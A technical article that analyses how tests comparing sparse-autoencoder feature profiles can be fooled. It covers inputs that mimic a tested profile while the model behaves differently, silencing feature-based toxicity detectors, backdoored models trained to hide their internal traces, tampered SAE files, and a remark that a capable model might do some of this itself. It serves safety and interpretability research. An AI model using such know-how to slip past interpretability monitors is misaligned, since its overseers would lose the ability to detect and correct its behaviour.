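# Adversarial Inputs That Match a Tested Sparse Autoencoder Feature Profile While Behavior Changes

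## What a feature-overlap test measures and how it can be misled

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to describe the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. It turns that state, a long vector of numbers that people can't read directly, into a short list of active features. Many of these features respond to something a person could name, such as a language, a topic or a tone. People use them to see what a model is processing, steer its output and flag harmful text.

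Testers could also use the feature lists to extend their results to new inputs, since they can't try a model on every input users will send. If a new input produces nearly the same features as one on which the model behaved well, the old result might cover the new input too. A feature-overlap test is a rule that accepts new inputs on this basis. Its value depends on what the feature list leaves out and on whether anyone had a reason to produce the match.

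### Activations, features and the autoencoder

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has one vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a 20-token prompt gives 720 activations. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mostly take their input from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

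The single numbers in an activation seldom mean anything alone. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis: a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, provided each concept is present only rarely. The concepts then lie along overlapping directions in one crowded space, and an SAE is an attempt to list which directions are in use. For an activation $h$ it computes

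$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

The first equation encodes the activation $h$ as a code $z$. Each row of $W_{enc}$ corresponds to one feature and is used to measure how far $h$ points in that feature's direction. The vector $b_{enc}$ shifts the results up or down, and the function $f$ sets most of them to zero. The entries of the resulting $z$ are the features, which many papers call "latents". The second equation decodes $z$ into $\hat{h}$, an approximation of $h$. It multiplies each active feature's direction, a column of $W_{dec}$, by the feature's strength, then adds the results and a constant. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) released SAEs for Qwen3-8B in which $z$ has 65,536 entries, with at most 50 or 100 above zero, depending on the version.

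There are three common choices of $f$. Suppose that four features stand at 3.0, 1.1, 0.4 and −1.2 before $f$ acts.

- ReLU zeroes the negative values and leaves 3.0, 1.1 and 0.4.
- JumpReLU also zeroes whatever falls below a positive threshold, which training sets separately for each feature. With a threshold of 0.5 it leaves 3.0 and 1.1. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced it to SAE training because a feature can come out slightly positive when its concept is absent, and ReLU lets these false positives through.
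- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained on activations from GPT-4, keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest. With $k = 1$ it leaves only 3.0.

The choice of activation function affects how lists of active features compare. With TopK, the number of active features is the same on practically every token, while with ReLU or JumpReLU it varies from token to token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a variant that selects the largest values across a whole batch of samples during training but applies a single threshold at inference, so the number also varies.

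The autoencoder is trained to keep $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while using few active features. These goals conflict, and $\hat{h}$ never quite equals $h$. The difference $h - \hat{h}$, called the reconstruction residual, is not in the list of features, but the model still computes with all of $h$, including the residual.

### Two measures of overlap

A feature profile is the set of features active on an input at stated layers and positions, with or without their activation strengths. The definition includes the layers and positions because researchers choose different ones. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, uses the features at the final token, as does *Qwen-Scope*. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, combine the active features from every token of the studied word into one set.

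Given two profiles, one can ask what share of the $k$ strongest features they have in common. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, call this the concept overlap ratio, and set $k$ to the number of features active on the input they compare against. The other common measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either set:

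$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If one input activates features 1 to 10 and another activates features 4 to 13, they share seven features. The first measure gives 7/10, or 0.70. The union has 13 features, so the Jaccard index gives 7/13, or about 0.54. A pass mark of 0.6 would accept this pair on the first measure and reject the same pair on the Jaccard index.

When two feature sets are the same size, the fraction they share, $s$, determines their Jaccard index, which is $s/(2-s)$. Choosing one measure over the other therefore changes the scores but not the ranking with a TopK SAE, whose sets are equal in size. With JumpReLU, set sizes vary, so the ranking can change too. If all 10 features of a tested input are active on a new input along with 30 others, the Jaccard index is 10/40, or 0.25, even though the new input activates every feature the tested one did. *Qwen-Scope* uses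 a one-sided measure, the fraction of one set that the other covers, and the result depends heavily on the direction. The features of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, cover 63% of those of GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, while GSM8K's features cover 10% of MATH's.

An overlap test based on one-sided coverage should measure how many of the new input's active features are in the tested set. If it checks only whether the tested features are present, a new input can pass with any number of extra features active, and those features may be the source of the problem. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this by reporting the Jaccard index together with the fraction of features that are newly active and the fraction that have gone silent (both 0.3 in the example of ten and ten). The paper also notes that the index is undefined when both sets are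 empty.

Karne compared sentences across all 62 layers of Google's Gemma-3-27B. English sentences and their English paraphrases had an average Jaccard index of 0.63, while English sentences and unrelated Russian ones still averaged 0.13.

Much of the information in the activations drops out of any such score:

- **Strength.** A feature barely above zero counts as much as the strongest one in the code. The top-$k$ share uses strength to decide which features enter the comparison and then forgets it.
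- **Position.** Pooling over tokens records that a feature was active somewhere and loses where. A final-token profile omits the features at every earlier position, though later layers can still draw on the activations there.
- **Layer.** A score belongs to one layer. When Karne compared English sentences with Russian paraphrases, the Jaccard index averaged 0.39 over the layers and peaked at 0.57, so a tester free to choose the layer could report either.
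- **Residual.** Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct has no effect on the score.

A stricter profile could also record how strongly each feature activates, at which token positions, and across several layers. But far fewer non-adversarial inputs would match it, and it still wouldn't measure the residual, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

### The argument that the test serves

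The overlap test stands in for an argument with three premises:

1. On a set of tested inputs, the model behaved well.
2. The new input has a feature profile similar to that of a tested input.
3. Inputs with similar feature profiles receive similar processing from the model, and so lead to similar behavior.

Therefore the test result carries over to the new input.

Premise 1 is a matter of ordinary evaluation, and premise 2 is a calculation. Premise 3 is the one at issue.

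Feature-overlap tests have some theoretical and empirical support. Sharkey and colleagues write that interpretability research rests on the hypothesis that models generalize by reusing shared computation. If that is right, inputs that activate the same features should often use the same computation. The closest published use of the idea is *Qwen-Scope*, which treats the features that a benchmark activates as a "compact fingerprint" of the abilities it tests, and argues from the 63% coverage that anyone who already runs MATH can safely drop GSM8K. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, feature overlap correlated at 0.68 with how similarly the two benchmarks scored a set of models, and at 0.76 after a correction for general ability. But even the higher figure leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained, and it describes averages over whole benchmarks, whereas an overlap test has to clear inputs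 one at a time.

Sharkey and colleagues also raise the main objection in principle, which is that an SAE decomposes the activations that go into and come out of a model's mechanisms, "but not the mechanisms themselves", which consist of the model's parameters and the operations that use them. A calculator displays 12 for both four times three and six plus six, so someone who sees only the display cannot tell which calculation produced it. Similarly, a feature profile partially describes a model's activations, and concluding that the model processes two inputs similarly requires further evidence about what it does with the features.

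Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) start from almost the same argument in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They assume a trusted set of inputs on which a model behaves normally, and ask whether a new input engages the "same internal mechanisms". To answer this, they measure how far the model's outputs on the new and trusted inputs depend on the same parameters. They do not compare activations because, they argue, an adversary can imitate normal ones.

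Their worry points to an ambiguity in premise 3. As a claim about ordinary text, it describes a correlation, which can hold despite rare exceptions. But someone searching for an input that passes the test and still produces bad behavior is looking for those exceptions, so their rarity in ordinary text is little reassurance. The search is a form of optimization pressure, and it succeeds when it finds mimicry, meaning an input that matches a tested profile but makes the model behave differently from how it did in the test. Adding more tests does not straightforwardly help. If the rule accepts a new input that resembles *any* tested profile, each added test widens the coverage but also gives the searcher another profile to match.

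### Four cases and what each actor must control

Results on the fragility of SAE features come from quite different situations, and a result from one often says little about another.

Someone who controls only the text given to the running system may choose an input to match a tested profile. To search well, they need to see the profile that each candidate produces, which in practice requires a copy of the model and its SAE. For open models, both are free to download. Li and colleagues treat the task as an optimization problem in which a few token edits to one input should bring its SAE code as close as possible to that of an unrelated input. In their experiments, changing a single token could nearly double the overlap with the target. But their search optimized only for the match. Full mimicry also requires the model to behave differently from what the tester saw on the matched input, and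 an attacker has to meet both requirements at once.

An actor may instead aim to silence a feature-based detector, a classifier or alarm that reads a few chosen features. *Qwen-Scope* includes a simple one that labels a text toxic if any feature from a short list is active at any token. On English text, it reached an F1 score of over 0.90, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The actor again controls only the text, but the task is looser because the listed features must stay at zero and the other tens of thousands can take any value. An input that evades the detector could have a profile unlike anything in the test set, and an overlap test would then reject it. So evidence that people can silence detectors does not show that they can match profiles, and a detector may be unsafe even if attempts to match profiles fail.

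In the third situation, the model itself has changed, so the input may be ordinary. Whoever controls the training data, the training objective or a standing prompt can push the model towards activations that an SAE encodes as familiar, while the published SAE stays the same. Conceivably, a capable model could do some of this on its own. Keenan and colleagues test models that were deliberately changed in this way. These language models have a hidden trigger and were trained to obscure the internal traces of the triggered behavior. A milder mismatch between model and SAE is common even without an adversary, because practitioners often apply an SAE trained on a base model to its chat version. The encoder may then receive kinds of activations that were absent from its training.

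The last possibility is a tampered SAE. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who publishes an altered SAE file and has no access after that. The victim controls the model, the prompts and the software that runs them. The attacker changes only the decoder, so any activation produces the same code $z$ as before, but the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ shifts. As a harmless stand-in for a malicious payload, the altered SAEs made three models insert an unrequested "Hello World" print statement into programs in about 88% to 92% of held-out tasks at the median layer, compared with zero for the original SAEs.

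This attack works only if the victim feeds $\hat{h}$ back into the model in place of $h$, as people do when they steer a model through its features. Many monitoring setups don't do this, and an SAE that only reads activations cannot change the model's behavior, whatever is in its decoder. A tampered encoder would threaten an overlap test more directly, because it could produce a familiar profile for an unfamiliar activation, but Ahlers and colleagues left the encoder untouched.

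## Why identical features do not guarantee identical behavior

A match can mislead even when nobody has tampered with the model or the SAE. If a new input has exactly the same code as a tested one, with the same features at the same strengths, the match is closer than any overlap test requires. The two activations can still differ, and the model can still respond differently to them.

### What an exact match fixes

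Write $e$ for the reconstruction residual, so that

$$h = \hat{h} + e.$$

The decoder computes $\hat{h}$ from the code $z$ and nothing else. If $h$ and $h'$ have the same code, they have the same decoded part, and subtracting one activation from the other leaves

$$h - h' = e - e'.$$

Because the two activations have identical features, they differ only in their residuals. Later layers can use this difference even though comparing features cannot detect it.

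How much the activations of two inputs with identical SAE codes can differ depends on the SAE. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, with about 16,000 features at each of 26 layers. On the paper's task prompts, the SAEs failed to reconstruct 6% of the activations' variance at the earliest layer and 53% at layer 22. At layer 22, two inputs with identical codes could in principle still differ in the part of the activations that accounts for more than half of the variance.

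One can also count the ways in which they could differ. An activation has $d$ numbers. For each active feature $i$, the encoder has computed

$$w_i \cdot h + b_i = z_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's row of $W_{enc}$ and $b_i$ its shift. If $k$ features are active, an equal code imposes $k$ such equations on $d$ unknowns. The solutions form a flat space of at least $d-k$ dimensions, and more if some of the rows $w_i$ are combinations of others. For the Qwen3-8B SAEs, with 4,096 dimensions and at most 50 or 100 active features, at least 4,046 or 3,996 directions stay free. Other recent SAEs are just as sparse: Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a model card for a newer set, lists targets of 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150 active features.

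A sparse autoencoder (SAE) code with 65,536 entries can't determine a 4,096-dimensional vector if too few entries are active. For a ReLU layer to give every pair of inputs different outputs, its active rows must span the whole input space, a condition set out in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020). Xie (2026), in *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer*, calculated how wide a layer with random weights and no biases must be to achieve this. The required width is below seven outputs per input dimension, probably near 6.7. SAEs are usually wider than that. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used one with eight features per dimension and another with sixteen. But about half of a random layer's outputs are active on a typical input, whereas an SAE keeps a fraction of a percent. Fifty active rows can't span 4,096 dimensions, so the code loses information because of the same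 sparsity that makes its features readable.

The count gives directions and no distances. The inactive features restrict movement too, because each has to stay inactive. Let $p_j$ be the value that the encoder computes for an inactive feature $j$ before thresholding, and $\tau_j$ its threshold. Moving a distance $t$ along a free direction $u$ of length one preserves the code only while

$$p_j + t\,(w_j \cdot u) < \tau_j$$

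for every inactive $j$. With 65,536 features and 50 active, that makes 65,486 conditions, and whichever feature reaches its threshold soonest sets the limit. (In a TopK SAE, the inactive features must instead stay below the weakest active one.) Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, showed that the activations with a given set of active features form an open, convex region. Because the region is open, there is always some room to move along every free direction, however little. Because it is convex, two activations with the same code have nothing but that code on the straight line between them.

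An attacker who controls only the text is also limited to activations that some sequence of tokens can produce. For most points in the free space that the equations allow, there may be no such sequence.

### A three-feature example

Suppose activations have three numbers and the SAE has three features, one along each axis, with a threshold of 0.5. The encoder copies each number that exceeds 0.5 and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder copies the code back. Now take two activations:

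$$h = (2,\ 1,\ 0.4), \qquad h' = (2,\ 1,\ -0.4).$$

Both activations have the code $(2, 1, 0)$, because neither 0.4 nor −0.4 exceeds the threshold, and both decode to $(2, 1, 0)$. The residuals are $(0, 0, 0.4)$ and $(0, 0, -0.4)$, which differ by $(0, 0, 0.8)$, as the activations do.

If a later layer computes $10h_3$, ten times the third number, it gets +4 from one activation and −4 from the other. If this output were the log-odds of refusing a request, the model would refuse with probability 98% for the first activation and 2% for the second.

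The residual in this example is only about 18% of the activation's length, or 3% of its squared length. The closest real figures are Gemma Scope's unexplained variances of 6% to 53%. The comparison is rough because variance is based on deviation from the average activation rather than total length.

The factor of ten is hypothetical, but SAE training does not rule it out. The usual training objective penalizes the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$, so an error of 0.4 receives the same penalty whether it lies in a direction that has no effect on the rest of the model or in one that the rest of the model amplifies.

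The third number can rise by only 0.1 before its feature becomes active, but it can fall to −100 without changing the code, because no feature points in that direction. Real SAEs have a milder form of this asymmetry. They have tens of thousands of features pointing in many directions, so it should be rarer for an activation to move this far without changing the code.

### How far the output can move

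A Lipschitz bound is the standard way to turn a difference in activations into a limit on the difference in outputs. A function $F$ has Lipschitz bound $K$ if its output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in its input. Let $F$ be everything the model does after the layer in question, with the activations at all other token positions held fixed. For two activations with equal codes,

$$\|F(h) - F(h')\| \le K\,\|h - h'\| = K\,\|e - e'\|.$$

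In the example, $K$ is 10 and the residuals differ by 0.8, so the bound is 8. The outputs, +4 and −4, are 8 apart.

Keeping the residuals small can rescue the overlap test only if $K$ is small enough to rule out a large change in behavior. A deep network applies one layer after another, so the simplest bound for the whole network is the product of the bounds for its layers, as *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) derives for a transformer's feedforward parts. Twenty layers that can each double a difference give a bound of about a million. The exact constant is hard to compute, and ordinary self-attention, which lets token positions exchange information, has no finite bound over all inputs.

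In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to build models with bounds that hold by design. Their 145-million-parameter transformer predicted the next token of internet text with 21% accuracy when they kept the bound below 10. To match an ordinary model's 39.4%, they had to let the bound grow to $10^{264}$. A bound that large, multiplied by a residual difference of any realistic size, is too loose to rule out any change in behavior.

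A huge bound doesn't mean that the model behaves wildly, though. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the same model's largest activation entry was 160, compared with 148,480 for the unconstrained baseline, and Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from its worst case. The bound therefore can't establish whether a match is safe or dangerous.

A more telling quantity is how the residual difference lines up with the directions to which the output is sensitive. For small differences,

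$$F(h) - F(h') \approx J\,(e - e'),$$

where $J$, the Jacobian, records how much each output changes per unit of change in each number of the activation. If $e - e'$ points in a direction that $J$ sends to zero, the output hardly moves however long the difference is. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a randomly oriented vector has only about 1/64 of its length along any one chosen direction. Ordinary residuals are not truly random, but this gives some reason to hope that most of what an SAE omits has little effect on any particular behavior. Someone who could aim the difference would get up to 64 times as much effect from the same length. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that a behavior suppressed by clamping chosen features can come back while they stay near their clamped values, mostly by way of the residual.

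### What weaker matches leave open

Practical tests settle for much less than an equal code. Once the codes differ, the gap between two activations has a second part:

$$h - h' = W_{dec}(z - z') + (e - e').$$

A test might use a TopK SAE with 50 active features per input and a pass mark of 0.6 on the Jaccard index. A new input that shares 38 active features with the tested input passes, with an index of 38/62, or 0.61. Its other 12 active features were not active on the tested input. If one of them responds to, say, requests for dangerous chemicals, the new input still passes.

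Comparing only which features are active, and ignoring their strengths, also allows the model's behavior to differ, even with a perfect SAE. It replaces the $k$ equations with $k$ inequalities, which leaves $d$ free directions instead of $d-k$. In the three-feature example, $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 9, 0)$ have the same active features and no residual, but a later layer that computes $h_1 - h_2$ gets +1 from the first and −8.4 from the second.

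Two prompts can also differ at positions or layers outside the comparison. If a test uses only the final token, the prompts could end the same way and have identical activations at that token, but differ earlier in something the model has not yet carried forward, such as an instruction near the beginning.

If two inputs produce identical activations at one layer at every position, everything the model computes from those activations is also identical, including its prediction of the next token. Later tokens could still diverge, because the model also reuses what earlier layers computed for the prompt. Identical SAE features do not provide the same guarantee, because the residuals can still differ at every position. The next layer can turn a difference in the residuals into one that its own SAE registers. Comparing several layers therefore gives a tester a chance of catching the difference,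 while comparing only one layer requires choosing a layer after the point where the difference becomes visible in the features.

Overlap also depends on the SAE, and different SAEs can fit the same activations. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is well known in sparse coding that a set of feature directions can approximate the data well without determining which features represent each input. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an extreme example in which the data lie along a single line. Infinitely many TopK SAEs can reconstruct every point without error, and two of them can use feature directions almost at right angles to each other.

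*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealized case that implies overlap scores can also change with the choice of SAE. One SAE has a single feature where another has several with the same decoder direction, each responding to a different subset of the inputs. Both SAEs produce the same reconstructions. Two inputs from different subsets, with no other features active, overlap completely under the first SAE and not at all under the second, though the model and its activations haven't changed.

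### Activating together and acting alike

Even a feature that means the same thing on both inputs needn't do the same thing. Suvorikova and colleagues work out the distinction for a slightly different problem. They compare features across two SAEs trained at the same point in a model, not two inputs to one SAE, and they define three ways in which a pair of features can be alike:

- **Decoder similarity** is the cosine of the angle between their directions.
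- **Activation similarity** measures how consistently they are active on the same inputs, with strengths taken into account. It runs from 0 to 1.
- **Causal similarity** compares what happens to the model's output when one removes each feature's contribution from the activation.

For small changes, and a Jacobian that is the same for every input, the three are related by a simple formula. The causal similarity of features $j$ and $k$ is

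$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \rho_{\text{act}}(j,k)\cdot \cos(J d_j,\ J d_k),$$

where $\rho_{\text{act}}$ is their activation similarity and $d_j$ and $d_k$ are their decoder directions. The cosine compares the directions after the rest of the model has acted on them, and it can be anything from −1 to 1. Under these assumptions, two features that are rarely active together can't have a high causal similarity. Two that are always active together can have any causal similarity at all.

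A construction in the paper shows that two nearly parallel features can have opposite effects. Let $u$ be a direction that has no effect on the output and $v$, at right angles to it, one that does. Point one feature along $u + 0.1v$ and another along $u - 0.1v$. The cosine between them is 0.98, and on most measures they would count as the same feature. But only the $v$ components affect the output, so the features' effects are exactly opposite. If the two features are always active together in the same proportion, their activation similarity is 1 and their causal similarity is −1. Features at right angles to each other can also have identical effects.

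In this construction, as in the three-feature example, two objects agree in almost all of their length, but the output depends on the small part where they differ. The paper therefore cautions that its own matches between features do not by themselves establish "equal effects on model outputs".

In a real model, the Jacobian $J(x)$ changes with the input. Removing feature $j$ from input $x$ changes the output by roughly $-z_j\,J(x)\,d_j$, so a feature with the same strength $z_j$ on two inputs can affect their outputs differently. For example, a feature for Paris might strongly raise the probability of "France" after a question about countries but have almost no effect after a request to count letters, even though the profile lists it at the same strength in both cases.

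### Sampling and searching

All of this establishes that exceptions are possible. Whether they matter depends on how common they are and on who is looking for them.

Suppose that among ordinary inputs that match some tested profile, one in 10,000 makes the model misbehave. A careful tester draws 1,000 matching inputs at random and checks each one. The probability of seeing no failure is

$$0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.90.$$

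Nine times out of ten, the tester finds no failures. The tester would need about 30,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. For ordinary users, a clean result isn't misleading, because the overlap test works for 9,999 of every 10,000 matching inputs they send.

Now suppose someone searches a million matching inputs for ones that make the model fail. On average, 100 of them will. The person needs only one, and testing about 46,000 inputs gives a 99% chance of finding at least one. They can then send that input repeatedly and raise the failure rate on their own traffic from one in 10,000 to whatever they like. Both people use the same model and SAE, but they select their inputs differently.

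These figures assume a blind search through ordinary text, and they count only the inputs that match. If one candidate in 1,000 matches, finding 46,000 matching inputs means trying about 46 million candidates. Few people would search blindly, though, and a guided search could need fewer. Someone with a copy of the model and its SAE can score each candidate, keep the best and vary it, which may produce text that no ordinary user would write. A failure rate measured on ordinary text is then a poor guide to whether the search will succeed.

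### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind such failures. It distinguishes the goal, which is what someone wants, from the proxy, which is what they measure. In an overlap test, the goal is for the model to process the new input as it did the tested one, and the proxy is the overlap score.

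*Regressional* failure does not require an adversary. If the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, selecting for high scores also selects for high noise. When goal and noise vary equally and independently around zero, an item that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. A tester who computes the overlap at every layer of a model and reports the highest is selecting slightly for noise, so the reported match is probably better than the real one.

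*Extremal* failure occurs when selection leads into a region where nobody has observed the relation between proxy and goal. One example in the paper is an instrument that gives biased readings when the wind exceeds its design speed. A string of tokens found by search may likewise be far from the text used to train the SAE and check the overlap score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this variant especially scary because behavior can change sharply with little or no warning, which makes the change harder to anticipate than plain noise.

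*Causal* failure comes from intervening on the proxy, as when a teacher raises the grades in the register without anyone learning more. The overlap test works, when it does, because similar processing of ordinary text tends to produce both similar features and similar behavior. Training a model to produce familiar features, or altering an encoder to output them, can break that link. The analogy with grades is imperfect when someone controls only the text, because later layers use the decoded part of an activation, whereas grades have no effect on what a pupil knows. Matching the decoded part therefore constrains the model to some extent.

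In *adversarial* failure, a second party with its own goals knows the proxy and selects inputs accordingly. This can work through any of the other three mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant add a case in which the quantity the adversary selects for is uncorrelated with the adversary's goal across all states, but correlated with it among the states that pass the other side's test. An auditor who checked ordinary inputs for that correlation would not find it. The adversary may also be the party that trained the model, and in theory a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

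The four categories explain how a proxy can fail, but not how badly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the severity depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large mismatches occur. They distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm, and long tails favor the strong form. Two overlap tests with the same average error can therefore fare very differently under search if one makes only small errors and the other is occasionally wrong by a lot.

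### Detecting and classifying adversarial inputs

One possible defense is a detector that rejects inputs optimized to match the tested profile. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, computing time aside, building such a detector is not much easier than making the model behave well on every input.

The theorem concerns a classifier that may also refuse to answer. Call it robust at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels the original input correctly and, for every altered version within $\epsilon$ of the original, either gives the correct label or rejects. From any such detector one can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. It works like this:

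1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects, search everything within $\epsilon/2$ of the input for something it accepts, and use the label it gives there.

To see why this succeeds, suppose an attacker has moved an input by at most $\epsilon/2$. The detector accepts the original, which lies within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered input, so the search always finds an accepted input. That input is at most $\epsilon/2$ from the altered one and therefore at most $\epsilon$ from the original. Within that distance, the detector never mislabels an input it accepts. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

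For text, the distance could be the number of tokens an attacker replaces. Suppose a detector of harmful requests withstood any four replacements that leave a request harmful. The construction would yield a classifier that withstood any two, but the classifier would be too slow to use, because a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens give about 1.9 trillion ways to replace two tokens. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ yields a slow detector robust at $\epsilon$.

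Tramèr's theorem links the difficulty of detecting adversarial inputs to that of classifying them robustly, but it doesn't show that detection is impossible. It applies when the distance measure obeys the triangle inequality and the alterations don't change the right answer. Freely rewording a request can change the right answer, so the theorem covers only some of what an attacker can do. Tramèr says the evidence at the time pointed to a shortage of data, rather than computation, as the main obstacle to robust classification. Letting the classifier run slowly, as the theorem does, therefore probably doesn't make the task easy.

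The theorem can be used to check claims that are too good. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors for images, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One was reported to have 75% accuracy against alterations of size 2.9. That implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Later attacks broke many of these detectors. Most of their designers had tested them only against fixed attacks, which were not adapted to the detector, and had concluded that they would withstand all attacks. Many such detectors rejected inputs by a simple statistical test on the network's internal features, much as an overlap test does.

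## Matched internal representations in image and sound models

Researchers were matching the internal states of image and sound networks years before sparse autoencoders became a common tool for language models. They optimize an input until all the activations in a chosen layer are close to those a reference input produces, which is a stricter match than an overlap test requires.

### Complete and partial matches

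A feedforward network passes its input through its layers once, in order. If two inputs put one layer in exactly the same state, the later layers receive only that state, so the output must be the same. If the inputs have different correct answers, that output is wrong for at least one of them. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls this excessive invariance.

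Mimicry is possible because two inputs can have matching SAE profiles but different residuals, which may change the output.

Mimicry breaks the premise that inputs with similar profiles lead to similar behavior. With excessive invariance, the premise holds, but the test result still doesn't carry over to the new input. Suppose a tester has confirmed that a model is right to call a dose of some medicine safe for an adult. If a question about a small child put the model in exactly the same state, the model would give the same answer, which would be wrong. An exact match under an SAE with no residual would rule out mimicry but not excessive invariance.

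### Photographs with another photograph's activations

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, started from two photographs, a source and a guide. They searched for an image that looks like the source but produces the guide's activations at layer $k$:

$$\min_{I}\ \|\phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I - I_s\|_\infty < \delta.$$

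Here, $\phi_k(I)$ is the state of layer $k$ on image $I$, $I_s$ is the source, and $I_g$ is the guide. The constraint keeps every color value within $\delta$ of its value in the source. Usually $\delta$ is 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change people can hardly see.

Most of the experiments used Caffenet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and targeted the 4,096 numbers in its last layer before the class scores. The search closed an average of 88% of the distance between source and guide at that layer, but only 34% at an early layer.

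Caffenet gave the altered image the guide's label in 95 of 100 random pairs. In the other five, it gave a label that matched neither the guide nor the source, which could happen only because the match was close but not complete. Five other networks gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of pairs. In one example, a person sees a car, but the network's activations are almost identical to those for a photograph of a dog. This is excessive invariance, since the network treats a car and a dog as the same thing.

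The altered images' activations weren't unusual, either. For 71% of Caffenet's pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three natural images as their nearest neighbors in activation space. A filter for abnormal activations would probably miss such images.

Learning doesn't seem to cause the match, since the search closed the same 88% of the distance on an untrained version of Caffenet with random orthogonal weights. But the match is specific to one network. Other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images, usually without giving the guide's label. The search also worked less well on low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters, where Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to allow changes large enough to make traces of the guide visible.

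The same paper includes a comparison relevant to partial matches. Sabour and colleagues also made ordinary adversarial images, optimized only to change the label, and used the Jaccard index to measure how much each altered image's active units overlapped with its source's. A unit is a single number in a layer, and it is active when it isn't zero.

| Layer of Caffenet | Optimized only to change the label | Optimized to match a guide |
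|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 94% | 78% |
| Third convolutional layer | 85% | 60% |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 70% | 33% |
| Last layer before the class scores | 39% | 12% |

A typical image from the middle column would pass an overlap test on the fifth convolutional layer with a threshold of 0.6, so the test would treat it as equivalent to its source even though the network labels the two differently. Mimicry follows the same pattern, but with SAE features instead of the network's own units. The overlap was this high even though the search did not optimize for it.

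### Different images with identical class scores

Jacobsen and colleagues removed the approximation by building an image classifier that can run backwards. Its final layer outputs as many numbers as the image contains. The classifier chooses a label using only the first 1,000, which are the class scores. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs, its top-scoring class was wrong 29.5% of the time, compared with 30.4% for ResNet18, a common network that cannot run backwards.

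Matched pairs came from running an image network in reverse, using the class scores from one photograph and the remaining output values from another. Each resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the 1,000 class scores of the first. Almost any content could be combined with any set of scores this way. A gradient search on ResNet152, which can't run in reverse, gave approximately the same result.

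Changing the unused numbers in this classifier can't change its answer, whereas changing an SAE's reconstruction residual can change the model's output. The experiment is therefore very strong evidence for excessive invariance but no evidence for mimicry.

Jacobsen and colleagues also point out that one image can illustrate two kinds of error, depending on which image it is compared with. Sabour's altered car illustrates too much sensitivity when compared with the original car, because a tiny change flipped the label, and too much invariance when compared with the dog. An overlap test compares an input with the tested input whose profile it matches, which corresponds to the dog.

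They trace the invariance to the usual training objective, which a network can satisfy without using all the evidence for the correct label. To show this, they added one bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, whose position indicated the digit. Their network made no errors on the training images, but when they removed the pixel, it misclassified 57% of the digits because it had learned to rely on the pixel and disregard the shape. They then added a penalty for leaving information about the class in the unused numbers, and the error fell to 35%, so training can reduce excessive invariance but did not eliminate it here.

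### Model metamers and human recognition

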